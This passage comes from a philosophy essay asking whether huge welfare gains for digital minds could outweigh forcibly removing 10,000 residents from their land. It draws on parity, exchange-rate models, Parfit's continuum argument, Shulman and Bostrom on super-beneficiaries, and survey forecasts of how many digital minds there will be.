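Rabinowicz rejects Gert's model because of cases like this one. Suppose that a trip to Australia and a trip to South Africa are on a par, and that adding a $100 bonus to either trip doesn't make it better than the other. Each trip is better with the bonus than without it, so on Gert's model its range with the bonus must lie wholly above its range without it. If the top of Australia's range without the bonus is at least as high as the top of South Africa's, then the range for Australia with the bonus lies wholly above the range for South Africa. Australia with the bonus is then better than South Africa, which contradicts the assumption that the bonus doesn't make either trip better than the other. If South Africa's range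 has the higher top, the same reasoning makes South Africa with the bonus better than Australia.

A more lenient rule counts one option as better than another if the top and bottom of its range are both at least as high as the other's and at least one is higher. Two options are on a par when one range lies strictly inside the other. Chang shows that this rule also has an unwelcome result. Suppose that apple, orange and pineapple juice are on a par in taste, and that a mixture of any two is better than either of them alone but not better than the third. The rule requires the three ranges to lie one inside another. But a mixture that is better than the juices with the widest and narrowest ranges must have a top at least as high as the widest range's and a bottom at least as high as the narrowest range's, so it must also be better than the third juice.

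According to Rabinowicz, the basic mistake is to consider the options one at a time. People may differ over how much they like a trip to Australia, but anyone who likes it should like it more with $100 added, and a separate range of values for each option can't express this. He therefore considers every rationally permissible ranking of the whole set of options. One option is better than another if every permissible ranking places it higher. Two options are equally good if every permissible ranking places them level, on a par if some place one higher and some place the other higher, and incomparable if no permissible ranking compares them.

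This model can explain the trips example. Suppose only two rankings are permissible, one with both Australian trips above both South African trips and one with the reverse. In each ranking, a trip with the bonus stands immediately above the same trip without it. The bonus then makes each trip better, but not better than the trip to the other country. Chang rejects analysing "better" in terms of permissible preferences, but her objection concerns what the word means, so the model can still represent how different ways of weighing the values rank the options.

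### Exchange rates in the land case

A weighing of the values at stake is *admissible* if reason permits it. Suppose that every admissible weighing has an exchange rate, the number of good years that exactly balances the removals. For illustration, suppose the rates run from 100,000 to 100 million, and that each rate covers everything the residents lose, including their own 50,000 good years. The lowest rate comes to 10 good years for each resident, and the highest to 10,000.

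A weighing ranks W above H if *w* is higher than its rate, and H above W if *w* is lower. The table shows the results for three weighings.

| Good years in W | Rate of 100,000 | Rate of 10 million | Rate of 100 million | H and W compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | H | H | H | H is better |
| 1,000,000 | W | H | H | On a par |
| 1,010,000 | W | H | H | On a par |
| 50 million | W | W | H | On a par |
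| 10 billion | W | W | W | W is better |

In the first row, W is better in total welfare, but the difference isn't enough to make W better overall on any admissible weighing. At one million good years, the weighings rank H and W differently, so the two are on a par. A 1% increase improves W on every weighing but doesn't change the ranking of H and W on any weighing in the table, so they remain on a par. The model therefore reproduces the judgements behind the small-improvement argument.

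When *w* exceeds 100 million good years, W is better than H because it is better on every admissible weighing. Starting from one million, *w* passes that point after 463 successive increases of 1%. The last increase, from about 99.2 million to about 100.2 million, makes W better, although it looks no more important than the one before it. The highest rate is 1,000 times the lowest, so if *w* starts anywhere between them, multiplying it by more than 1,000 always ends parity. In general, the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest determines how large an improvement can be without ending parity.

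Raising the ceiling above 100 million, as a defender of dignity may want to do, only delays the end of parity. To keep H and W on a par at ten billion good years, some admissible weighing must have a rate above ten billion, which is more than a million good years for each resident. If the highest rate were a trillion, W would be better than H at any number of good years above a trillion.

### The general result

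The particular figures don't matter. Two conditions are enough to guarantee that some finite gain makes W better than H:

1. Every admissible weighing has a finite exchange rate, and ranks W above H whenever *w* is higher than that rate.
2. The rates have an upper bound, a number *R* that none of them exceeds.

If both conditions hold and *w* is greater than *R*, then *w* is greater than the rate of every admissible weighing. Every admissible weighing therefore ranks W above H, so W is better. Conversely, if W is better than H at some value of *w*, then every admissible weighing ranks W above H there, so no admissible weighing has a rate greater than that value.

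The second condition is easy to overlook. The first guarantees only that, for each admissible weighing, some gain is large enough to make W better *on that weighing*, whereas the conclusion requires a single gain that makes W better *on all of them*. There may be no such gain, even though each weighing has one that is large enough for it, just as every person has a mother but nobody is the mother of everyone.

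Suppose, for example, that the admissible rates are one million, ten million, 100 million, and so on without end. Every rate is finite, but whatever the value of *w*, some admissible weighing has a higher rate and ranks H above W, so W never becomes better. This can happen only if there are infinitely many admissible weighings. If a hundred people weigh the removals against the gain, each with a finite rate, they all rank W above H once the gain exceeds the highest of their rates.

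Parity between careers ends because it is plausible that every admissible weighing of them has a finite rate and that these rates have a common ceiling. Reasonable people may disagree about how much extra pay would make the clarinettist's career better than the lawyer's, but it is hard to believe that someone could reasonably demand any sum, however large. Someone who says that H and W stay on a par however large the welfare gains needs a reason to think that at least one of these conditions fails for dignity.

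### Vagueness and rough equality

The result is the same if we replace parity with vagueness. On the vagueness view, as Elson describes it, there are several acceptable ways to weigh the different aspects of creativity. Mozart comes out ahead on some and Michelangelo on others, so it is indeterminate who is more creative. In the land case, the admissible weighings become different acceptable ways of making "better" precise. Between 100,000 and 100 million good years, it is indeterminate whether W is better. Above 100 million, W is better on all of them, so it is definitely better.

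A large enough improvement also ends ignorance about which option is better. If there is a single correct rate, and we know only that it lies between 100,000 and 100 million, we can't tell which option is better at one million good years, but we can at ten billion.

Rough equality, as Qizilbash presents it, ends when one of the two things compared improves significantly. In a simple model, H and W are roughly equal as long as the difference in their value stays within a certain margin. If each good year adds the same amount of value to W, the difference will eventually exceed any finite margin. But if later years add less and less, the difference may never exceed the margin.

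The upper edge of the zone is presumably vague, but the zone is still bounded above if some rates are definitely too high. Suppose a rate of 50 million is definitely admissible, any rate above 200 million is definitely not, and the rates in between are borderline. If *w* is 100 million, it is unclear whether W is better than H or on a par with it, but if *w* is ten billion, W is definitely better.

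## How large could the welfare of digital minds become?

Whether anyone will ever face a gain above the highest admissible exchange rate depends on how large *w* can get. The illustrative ceiling of 100 million good years would be a large gain from one piece of land. If 10,000 human newcomers each enjoyed 80 good years there, they would gain 800,000 good years in total, and it would take 125 such generations to reach 100 million.

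### The utility monster

In 1974 Robert Nozick described "utility monsters", beings that gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Utilitarians hold that we ought to produce as much total welfare as possible, so they seem to have to sacrifice everyone to the monster, which Nozick found unacceptable. In 1984 Derek Parfit observed that we can hardly imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as the best human lives. But he thought large populations could give similar results, and there is no conceptual limit on the number of people.

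Either longer lives or more digital minds can make *w* large. Ten billion good years could be a million years for each of 10,000 digital minds, or one year for each of ten billion.

### Getting more welfare from the same resources

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that having a larger population is only one of nine ways in which digital minds could derive more welfare than humans from the same resources. Some of these ways work only on particular theories of well-being. Hedonists, for example, think well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, while objective list theorists count goods such as knowledge and friendship whether or not a person enjoys them.

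| Path | What would differ from human life | Theory of well-being it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reproductive capacity | New minds appear as fast as hardware allows | Almost any |
| Cost of living | Each mind needs fewer resources | Almost any |
| Subjective speed | A mind experiences more time in each calendar year | Any on which experienced time is what counts |
| Hedonic skew | Pleasure fills more of a mind's time | One that counts pleasure |
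| Hedonic range | Pleasures are more intense than a human brain allows | One that counts pleasure |
| Inexpensive preferences | A mind wants things that are easy to provide | One that counts satisfied preferences |
| Preference strength | A mind wants things more strongly than we can | One that counts satisfied preferences |
| Objective goods and flourishing | A mind achieves more, knows more or has deeper friendships | Objective list or flourishing |
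| Mind scale | Minds are much smaller or larger than ours | Any on which welfare and cost grow at different rates |

The argument from cost of living requires few assumptions about well-being. Shulman and Bostrom expect the hardware for a digital mind to cost far less than keeping a human body alive. They give a hypothetical example in which the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, or 120 times as much life. In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, Mathers objects that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence that digital minds would be cheap to sustain, beyond the falling price of hardware.

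Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than human neurons fire, so Shulman and Bostrom think humanlike digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than we do, and perhaps millions. If experienced time is what counts, 10,000 minds running at a thousand times human speed would live through ten million years every calendar year.

But Shulman and Bostrom cite Robin Hanson's argument that doubling a mind's speed takes nearly twice the hardware, up to speeds well beyond human speed. Within that range, a fixed amount of hardware produces about as many years of experience whether it runs a few fast minds or many slow ones. Running minds faster therefore affects who receives the welfare more than the total amount.

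The hedonic paths start from an evolutionary argument. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose all its future offspring, but no single meal or mating brings a comparable gain. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, and engineers could build minds without that imbalance. Mathers doubts that the maximum intensity of pleasure can vary between conscious individuals, because it is very hard to say what would make one individual's pleasure more intense than another's. Shulman and Bostrom consider the possibility that pleasure reaches its maximum when it fully captures a mind's attention, though they suspect that a larger mind could contain more of it.

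Preferences are easier to engineer. A designer could give a mind the wish that at least fourteen stars exist, which would be satisfied without using any resources. Some theories exclude such unreasonable preferences, and the land case suggests a reason to, since it is hard to believe that any number of satisfied wishes about stars could weigh against people's homes. Very strong preferences raise a different problem, because there is no natural common scale for comparing preferences across minds. Methods that give every agent's preferences equal influence mostly rule out super-beneficiaries of this type.

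On objective list theories, a digital mind might gain welfare by pursuing elaborate projects without getting tired, or by keeping up more and deeper friendships than any human could. Mathers replies that the best lives may need a balance of goods, and that a mind that never tires of one good has little reason to move on to another.

The last path concerns the size of minds. If a mind's welfare grows more slowly than its cost as it gets larger, a given budget produces the most welfare when spent on vast numbers of tiny minds. If welfare grows faster than cost, a few giant minds do best. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient.

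So the case for a very large *w* does not depend on any one theory of well-being. Almost any theory allows welfare to grow by copying digital minds and running them with few resources, and these two paths would be enough to produce enormous totals. The more exotic paths matter mainly for how much a single mind could gain.

### More welfare, more minds, or higher status

Mathers objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate some of these questions. Super-beneficiaries are by definition unusually efficient individuals, yet the first path to them that Shulman and Bostrom list is rapid copying. A large population of digital minds might produce most of the world's welfare even if none of its members were more efficient than a human. Mathers allows that the mistake may be only a misplaced subsection.

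The objection is sound, but it doesn't reduce *w*, which is a total. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) shows that numbers alone can make such a total very large. There are about 10 billion billion insects. If each has even a millionth of an average human's capacity for pleasure and pain, together they have the capacity of ten trillion humans, more than a thousand times the present population. The paper leaves open whether we should accept this result or reject its premises.

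Moral status is separate from both welfare and numbers. Shulman and Bostrom call a being with superhuman moral status a "super-patient". On Shelly Kagan's view, which they cite, the same interest has more moral weight when it belongs to a being with higher status. Higher status would not add good years to *w*, but each year would count for more, so it would take fewer to balance the removals. If the minds' status doubled the weight of their interests, an exchange rate of 100 million good years would fall to 50 million.

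In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives a reason to think that moral standing may not rise above the human level. We don't believe that people who feel more joy and suffering in everyday life deserve more consideration than even-tempered people, or that more rational or creative people do. This suggests that the capacities behind moral standing matter only up to a threshold. A being far above the threshold would then have the same moral standing as we do.

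Schwitzgebel sees ways around the threshold. A being might have so much more of some capacity that it differs from us in kind, or it might have a morally important capacity that we can't conceive of, as a sea turtle can't conceive of cryptocurrency. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong are also wary of the "suspiciously convenient" idea that only humans pass the threshold that matters most. Still, belief in human equality gives a reason to expect a threshold, and there is no similar reason to expect a limit on the number of minds. Even if status stops rising, *w* can still grow as more minds, or happier ones, come into existence.

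Digital minds may be hard to count. Schwitzgebel's *Strange Intelligence* (2026) describes "fission-fusion monsters", artificial persons who can divide and merge at will. They are a problem for theories of individual rights, which rely on counting stable persons, much as utility monsters are a problem for theories that add up welfare. If a mind splits into a hundred copies for an afternoon and then merges again, it may be indeterminate whether one being or a hundred gained from the site, though the total number of good years could still be fairly clear.

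### What experts expect

*Futures with Digital Minds* reports a survey of 67 people, including researchers on digital minds and AI, philosophers and professional forecasters, conducted in February and March 2025. Caviola and Saad asked them to suppose that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to count only minds with at least roughly human welfare capacity. The participants then estimated how long it would take for the combined welfare capacity of digital minds to match that of various numbers of humans.

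| Welfare capacity matched | Median estimate | Mean, without those who answered "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 year | 12.9 years |
| 1 million humans | 2 years | 33.2 years |
| 1 billion humans | 5 years | 89.2 years |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 years | 497.6 years |

The gap between the columns comes from a fairly small number of participants who expected growth to take centuries or longer. Those who expected fast growth pointed out that once a company can run one such mind, it can probably run many. They also estimated that if a digital mind needs about as much computation as a human brain, roughly 10^15 operations a second, a trillion minds would need 10^27, which may be available by the time the first one exists. Others mentioned shortages of energy and capital, legal bans, and weak demand.

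The supposition about 2040 is a big one, since the median probability that digital minds would exist by then was only 40%. The sample also probably overrepresented people who take digital minds seriously. The question was about capacity for welfare, which a suffering mind has as well as a happy one. When Caviola and Saad asked whether the welfare of digital minds would be positive on balance, the answers leaned only slightly towards yes. A trillion humans' worth of capacity could therefore produce far fewer than a trillion good years per calendar year, or even a net loss.

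Participants were more doubtful about super-beneficiaries, which the survey defined as minds with more than 1,000 times a typical human's welfare capacity. They estimated the share of all digital welfare that such minds would account for ten years after the first digital mind. The median estimate was 7.5%, the mean was 23.1%, and the most common answer was zero. Sceptics cited technical obstacles and the lack of a commercial motive, and some suspected that welfare grows less than proportionally with computing power. A few doubted that "1,000 times a human's welfare" means anything. Others thought the share would be close to either 0% or 100%, because a few super-beneficiaries could outweigh all other digital minds.

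On these forecasts, a vast *w* would come mainly from the number of digital minds. In the newer *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Derek Shiller estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. Shiller counts systems that look like candidates for moral concern, for instance because they have stable goals and flexible intelligence, whether or not they feel anything. In the median case, most are virtual friends, assistants and game characters, whose numbers depend on how many humans want them. The extreme totals come from simulated people and replacements for office workers, whose numbers need not depend on the size of the human population.

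### Do small benefits add up?

If *w* is ten billion and the site gives each mind one extra good hour, it must serve about 88 trillion minds. Someone could accept that total and still deny that it outweighs the removals, because no mind gains more than an hour while each resident loses a home.

*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve 2014) defends a principle that supports this reaction. Many people think that we ought to save one person from death rather than any number of people from a very minor harm, but that we ought to save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than one from death. On Voorhoeve's principle, claims add up only if each is strong enough relative to the strongest claim that competes with it. Weaker claims count for nothing, however many there are. *On Limited Aggregation* traces a similar idea to Frances Kamm, who held that some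 gains are too small to include in a decision when much more is at stake for someone else.

The principle would block the growth of *w* wherever each mind gains only a little. That covers the extra hour for 88 trillion minds, and probably tiny minds that are barely capable of welfare. It may also block growth from copying minds, on the common view that a being has no claim to be brought into existence. On that view, if the site were never built, the minds it would have housed would have no claims to add up.

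The principle would not stop paths that give a great deal to each mind. If the ten billion good years go to 10,000 existing minds, each gains a million years, and the claim of someone who would lose five good years is small by comparison. Subjective speed matters most here because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, its benefits can go to minds that already exist. A site that gives many minds a small benefit could instead give a few of them a very large one with roughly the same hardware, so the principle protects the residents less than it seems to.

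Limited aggregation also faces a well-known problem, which *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* credits to Joe Horton and tries to answer. Suppose that enough people with sprained wrists would outweigh one person who will lose a leg, although no number of them would outweigh a death. Now add one person who will die to each side. The sprains no longer count, because there is a death on the other side, but the leg still does, so the side with the leg wins. Adding a death to each side has reversed the verdict. Limited aggregation is also hard to make precise in general. *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (Zhang 2024) reports that T. M. Scanlon, whose moral theory centres on what we can justify to each individual, later said that the part of his own book on aggregation seemed to him the least satisfactory.

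Voorhoeve's principle is about what we ought to do, while parity is about which outcome is better. Someone could think that we ought to leave the residents in their homes and that W would still be the better outcome. To deny that W is better, a defender of dignity needs the stronger claim that scattered small benefits don't add up to enough good to outweigh a serious loss.

### Arbitrarily large and very large

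The concept of welfare sets no upper limit on *w*, but a finite supply of matter and energy does if each good year uses up some minimum amount of it. If a trillion minds with human welfare capacity flourished for a century, they would have 100 trillion good years, or ten billion for each of the 10,000 residents. Far larger totals may be possible within that limit.

This could reassure a defender of dignity who cares only about real choices. If some admissible weighing has a rate above the largest *w* that anyone could bring about, then H and W are on a par at every attainable value above the lower edge of the zone of parity. The zone would still have an upper edge, but at a value of *w* that nobody could bring about.

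This defence has two weaknesses. It makes the security of people's homes depend on physics, so a discovery that doubled the supply of usable energy could turn W into the better outcome. It also protects large groups better than small ones. Suppose that the highest rate for removing all 10,000 residents is ten quadrillion good years, a hundred times what the trillion minds would enjoy in their century. If rates are proportional to the number of people removed, the highest rate is one trillion years per resident. The minds' 100 trillion good years would then outweigh removing any group smaller than 100, though not removing all the residents. Most defenders of dignity will want to protect a single household as firmly as a town, and a high ceiling on the rates does not do that.

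### Sharing the world

Conflicts between humans and digital minds may rarely be all or nothing. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing resources in a world with super-beneficiaries:

- (A) Humans get everything.
- (B) Super-beneficiaries get everything.
- (C) Super-beneficiaries get 99.99%, and humans get 0.01%.

By total welfare, C is about 99.99% as good as B. They think C may be at least 90% as desirable as A from an ordinary human point of view, because digital minds could make the world many orders of magnitude richer than it is now. Mathers notes that they don't explain the second estimate. Presumably the reason is that further resources do little for people who are already very well off. Mathers adds that Bostrom earlier suggested future humans might find new and expensive ways of becoming happier.

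In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) repeat the comparison and tentatively suggest three minimums for humanity, in decreasing order of plausibility. Everyone should have access to at least a fantastically good life, everyone should have at least one quadrillionth of the resources of the accessible universe, and existing humanity should control a significant fraction of those resources, such as 10%. A quadrillionth each for about eight billion people totals 0.0008%, well below the share that C allots to humans.

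In the land case, if the government could compromise by building elsewhere, *w* should measure only the difference in welfare between this site and the next best one. Suppose this site would yield ten billion good years and another, on empty land, would yield 99.5% as many. The removals would then gain 50 million good years, which is inside the illustrative zone of parity, whereas ten billion is far above it.

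Compromise is harder when resources are scarce or when equal treatment causes the conflict. Shulman and Bostrom consider a universal basic income that digital minds can claim on the same terms as humans. If the minds multiply quickly, an equal payment falls below what a human needs to survive. A payment that aims at equal benefits might buy a digital mind a year of life rather than a human a day. Mathers replies that many countries already pay disabled people more because they need more, and few people consider this unfair to everyone else, so a state could probably pay humans more too.

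A generous split doesn't settle the question of outweighing either. Exchange rates compare amounts, and the humans' 0.01% could be a large amount even though it is a small enough proportion to make C look nearly as good as B. If a trillion digital minds could flourish for a million years on all the resources, that 0.01% would be worth 100 trillion good years to the minds. This is about 12,000 good years per person now alive, more than the 10,000 per resident at the top of the illustrative range. If the same range applied to all of humanity, the outcome would be better if the minds took the last 0.01% too.

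## Which kinds of parity survive every increase in welfare?

H and W can stay on a par however many good years the digital minds gain only if their parity is of an unusual kind. Philosophers worked out what this kind must be like in population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. There too, one side of the comparison can grow without limit, and many people want to deny that growth alone could make that side better than the other.

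### Parfit's continuum argument

Parfit imagines a series of worlds. World A has many people, all with an excellent quality of life. World B has many more people, whose lives are all slightly less good. Each later world has more people and slightly less good lives than the one before, down to world Z, where a vast number of people have lives barely worth living. At each step the gain in numbers seems to outweigh the slight loss in quality, so each world seems better than the one before. Because "better than" is transitive, Z is then better than A. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion and thought we should reject it.

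Broome (2025) argues in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy* that some arguments of this form are invalid. Parfit instead accepts the logic and denies that each world is better than the one before. He suggests that many neighbouring worlds are imprecisely equally good. His example is people who stop developing at a certain age. Perhaps some larger number of the best lives open to people who stop at twelve would always be no worse than the best adult lives. The same might be true of people who stop at eleven compared with those who stop at twelve, and so on down to infancy. It does not follow that some number of lives with only a baby's pleasures would be no worse than the best adult lives, because "not worse than" is not transitive when comparisons are imprecise.

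Parfit grants that it can seem odd to deny that a slight loss of quality is worth a huge gain in numbers, but he defends this denial as less implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion.

Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), crediting Toby Handfield, point out in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* that one break in the series is not enough. Suppose that A is better than Z, and that the only neighbours on a par are P and the next world, Q. Every other step is an improvement, so P is at least as good as A, and Z is at least as good as Q. Since A is better than Z, P must be better than Q, which contradicts their being on a par. Two or more breaks avoid this contradiction.

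### Why ordinary parity does not stop the argument

Suppose that world A has a million people, and that B is on a par with A when B has two million. If B with ten million people would be better than A, a defender of the continuum argument can use that version of B instead. The same change works at any step where adding people would end the parity. So the series still reaches Z unless, at some step, no number of people at the next level of quality would make that world better than the one before it.

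Rabinowicz (2020), in *Can Parfit's Appeal to Incommensurabilities in Value Block the Continuum Argument*, calls incommensurability that survives every improvement persistent, and describes it as "highly atypical". Parity between two careers, for example, ends when the salary in one rises enough. Handfield and Rabinowicz make a similar point about what they call radical incommensurability, and consider it a drawback of resisting continuum arguments this way. Herlitz (2020), in *Spectrum arguments, parity and persistency*, finds that parity can block these arguments only if it can persist.

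Chang, in *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, uses the repair against Parfit. She argues that if imprecise equality is a kind of equality, a large enough improvement to one item should make it better than the other. She proposes instead a zone in the middle of the series where each world is on a par with the one before. She accepts that parity in this zone has to persist, and that this would be implausible for careers, but she thinks some kinds of value allow it.

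Chang's main example is pain. She compares 65 years of excruciating torture with 70 years of slightly less intense torture. She thinks the extra years don't make the longer torture worse, because either one destroys any prospect of a normal life. The two aren't equally bad either, since making the 65 years slightly milder would improve them without making them better than the 70. So they are on a par, and adding more years would not change that. Chang calls this "quantity swamping" and thinks it also happens with vast numbers of people living at subsistence level. In her view, a world with a billion such people is on a par with an otherwise similar world that has 100,000 more, although each extra life adds some value.

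This is hard to accept in the land case. If good years for digital minds were swamped in this way, W with ten billion good years would be on a par with W with one billion. A government that had already decided to build could then give the minds a tenth of the welfare they might have had, without saving anyone anything, and still not choose the worse outcome. The land case assumes that each good year counts, and a defender of dignity need not deny this if parity can persist for another reason.

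### Opposing preferences that reason permits

Rabinowicz analyzes parity in terms of permissible preferences. On his account, parity persists if it remains rationally permissible to prefer either side no matter how large one of them becomes.

Hájek and Rabinowicz show how this could happen with four groups of music lovers. One group spends its lives listening to Bach, a larger group to Strauss, a still larger one to the saxophonist Kenny G, and a huge one to the local army band. Each permissible ranking counts some of these as real music and the rest as muzak. A large enough increase in numbers makes up for a slight decline in quality within music or within muzak, but no increase makes up for the drop from music to muzak. The rankings disagree only about where that drop occurs.

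| Where muzak begins | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Army band | Kenny G, Strauss, Bach, army band |
| Kenny G | Strauss, Bach, army band, Kenny G |
| Strauss | Bach, army band, Kenny G, Strauss |

Two of the three rankings put the Strauss listeners above the Bach listeners. On the third, Strauss counts as muzak, and no number of Strauss listeners would outweigh the Bach listeners. The two groups are therefore on a par and remain so as the Strauss audience grows. But all three rankings put the Bach listeners above the army band's listeners, so the series does not end in a repugnant conclusion.

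Sharp drops like these are unavoidable if every permissible ranking is transitive and compares every pair of populations. Hájek and Rabinowicz prove that if such a ranking places the last population below the first, then at some step it must rank one population above every population, however large, at the next level of quality.

Rabinowicz concludes that Parfit has to give up one of his assumptions, which Parfit calls the Simple View. On that view, any life worth living makes the world in one way better, the value of such lives does not diminish as their number grows, and their combined value has no upper limit. This conflicts with the drops. A life with Strauss is nearly as good as a life with Bach. If every additional Strauss life adds the same amount of value, enough of them should outweigh any finite number of Bach lives, unless the slight difference in music matters infinitely more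 than a whole life. If additional lives add less and less value, and their total value stays below some limit, the difference in music doesn't have to matter infinitely more.

Parfit expected this objection. He grants that his view is contradictory if we represent the value of each world by a number, but replies that we shouldn't represent value that way. He thinks one thing can be truly better than another of very different quality even though no scale gives each a position. But neighbouring worlds hardly differ in quality, so this reply is weakest at the steps where the drops have to occur.

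Dignity and welfare are different kinds of value, not adjacent members of a series. Parfit mentions writers who reject infinite differences between similar things but allow that they may make sense between different categories, as in Cardinal Newman's claim that sin is infinitely worse than pain. A defender of dignity can therefore keep the assumption that each good year adds the same value and still hold that we may rationally refuse any number of such years.

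### What persistent parity requires in the land case

For H and W to stay on a par as *w* grows without limit, two things must be true:

- At every value of *w*, some admissible weighing ranks H above W. Otherwise W eventually becomes at least as good.
- At some value of *w*, some admissible weighing ranks W above H. Otherwise W never gets on a par with H, and H is simply better or at least as good throughout.

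The second requirement only has to be met at one value of *w*, since a weighing that ranks W above H there also does so at every higher value. The first is harder to meet, and it fails in the earlier exchange-rate example, where no rate exceeds 100 million good years. There are several ways to depart from that model.

### One weighing that puts dignity first

We can keep the rates of 100,000, 10 million and 100 million and add a fourth admissible weighing that gives dignity lexical priority over welfare. This weighing ranks H above W whatever the value of *w*. Below 100,000 good years, all four weighings favour H, so H is better. Above 100,000, at least one weighing favours W while the lexical weighing still favours H, so the two are on a par. Above 100 million, only the lexical weighing favours H, but that is enough to keep the two on a par however large *w* becomes.

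A defender of dignity has to show less under this lexical model than under the claim that dignity trumps welfare. To defend trumping, they must show that everyone who would ever accept the removals for the sake of the minds is mistaken. Under the lexical model, they need only show that refusing, however large the welfare gain, is one reasonable position among others. That is much easier to believe about forced removal than about a clarinettist's salary. Unlike a high but finite ceiling on the rates, the model also protects one household as firmly as a town, provided the lexical weighing gives priority to each person's dignity.

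Chang's objection to Rabinowicz applies here. A weighing that reason permits in a hard case should also be permissible in easier ones. One unusual weighing may then put two outcomes on a par even though nearly everyone would confidently rank one above the other. A defender of dignity could answer that the lexical weighing is admissible only for serious violations, such as driving people from their homes, but would then have to explain where serious violations begin.

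### Finite rates without an upper bound

Suppose instead that every admissible weighing sets a finite rate for trading dignity against welfare, but that the rates are one million good years, ten million, 100 million and so on without end. As in the earlier example, W never becomes better than H, so the two remain on a par at every welfare level above one million good years.

In this unbounded model, the protection does not depend on the number of residents either. If a household of four has 1/2,500 of the rate for all 10,000 people, its rate still has no upper bound.

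It is hard to explain why the rates should have no upper bound. We can't trust the natural argument that if one rate is reasonable, a slightly higher one must be too. That argument would let us start from a million good years and reach any number by raising the rate 1% at a time, but the same reasoning would imply that no salary could make the clarinettist's career better than the lawyer's.

A defender of dignity could argue more directly that no finite rate is definitely too high. But if someone may reasonably demand a trillion good years, or a trillion trillion, it is hard to see why refusing every finite offer would be unreasonable. Most people who accept the unbounded model therefore have little reason to exclude the lexical weighing. The model shows that persistent parity is logically possible even if no one treats dignity as infinitely valuable, although this kind of parity is harder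 to justify.

### A ceiling on the value of welfare

A third possibility is that some admissible weighings cap the total value of welfare. Each additional good year still makes W better, but by less and less. Parfit's example of a sum that keeps growing but stays below a limit is a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on, which never exceeds one.

Suppose the removals are a loss of 9 units of value. On one weighing, *w* good years are worth 8*w*/(*w* + 1 billion) units, with a ceiling of 8. On another, they are worth 12*w*/(*w* + 1 billion) units, with a ceiling of 12. The table compares these two weighings with a third that has no ceiling. On the third, *w* good years are worth the base-10 logarithm of *w*, so each unit takes ten times as many years as the last.

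| Good years in W | Ceiling of 8 | Ceiling of 12 | Logarithm, no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.01 | 0.01 | 6 |
| 1 billion | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 10 billion | 7.3 | 10.9 | 10 |
| 1 trillion | Just under 8 | Just under 12 | 12 |
| 1 billion billion | Just under 8 | Just under 12 | 18 |

The weighing with a ceiling of 8 never ranks W above H, because 8 is less than 9. The weighing with a ceiling of 12 ranks W above H when *w* exceeds three billion. If both are admissible, H and W are on a par at every value above three billion, and H is better at every value below it.

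Whether parity survives depends on where the ceilings lie relative to the loss. If every admissible weighing had a ceiling below 9, they would all rank H above W at every value of *w*, so there would be no parity. If every ceiling were above 9, each weighing would have a finite exchange rate, and with finitely many weighings W would be better once *w* was large enough. Infinitely many ceilings above 9 that came ever closer to it would give the unbounded model again. With the same formula, ceilings of 9.1, 9.01 and 9.001 correspond to exchange rates of 90 billion, 900 billion and nine trillion good years.

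One of Parfit's two reasons to be wary of ceilings is that they make the value of a life depend on how many others exist at the same level. In the land case, W might then add little because digital minds are already flourishing elsewhere. If they already enjoy a billion good years, those years account for 6 of the 12 units available on the more generous weighing. The computing site can then add less than 6, which is not enough to balance a loss of 9. Both weighings now favour H at every value of *w*, so H is better than W, no longer on a par with it, although nothing about the residents or the site has changed.

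Parfit's stronger objection is about suffering. We can't plausibly say that the badness of wretched lives levels off as their number grows, so that additional victims hardly matter. He thinks it is also implausible to apply the ceiling only to good lives. Suppose that one year in every million at the site is a year of serious suffering. If only the good years have a ceiling, the badness of the suffering keeps growing in proportion to *w* while the value of the good years levels off. Beyond some size, expanding the site makes things worse, even if the minds in it are overwhelmingly happy. Some people may accept this, but it is a large commitment to make in order to protect people's homes.

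### Diminishing value is not enough

A ceiling is necessary because the value of welfare can grow without limit even if additional welfare matters less and less, as the last column of the table shows. On the logarithmic weighing, W passes 9 units as soon as *w* exceeds a billion. If the loss were worth 15 units, W would outweigh it above a quadrillion good years. Any finite loss *D* has an exchange rate of 10 to the power *D*, though that rate may be astronomically high.

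Valuing welfare logarithmically makes the zone of parity much wider. If reasonable people value the loss anywhere from 6 to 12 units, the welfare needed to balance it ranges from a million to a trillion good years, so a twofold disagreement about the loss becomes a millionfold disagreement about the welfare. Someone who considers only realistic gains could mistake such a zone for one that never ends.

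Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, proposes a view of this kind for super-beneficiaries. Hong assumes that the resources needed for one happy human could sustain ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times as much welfare. Most theories on which only welfare has value then imply that the world gets better each time super-beneficiaries replace a human. To avoid this, Hong applies prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off, to groups. Hong adds up the welfare within each group, applies a function that rises ever more slowly to each total, and sums the results. A further benefit to a group therefore does less good the better off the group already is.

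Hong gives two examples of such a function, the square root and the natural logarithm. If humans and super-beneficiaries divide a fixed stock of resources, humans get about 0.1% under the square root and about half under the natural logarithm. But neither function has an upper limit, so even one that gives humans a fair share of a fixed stock does not protect them against a large enough welfare gain.

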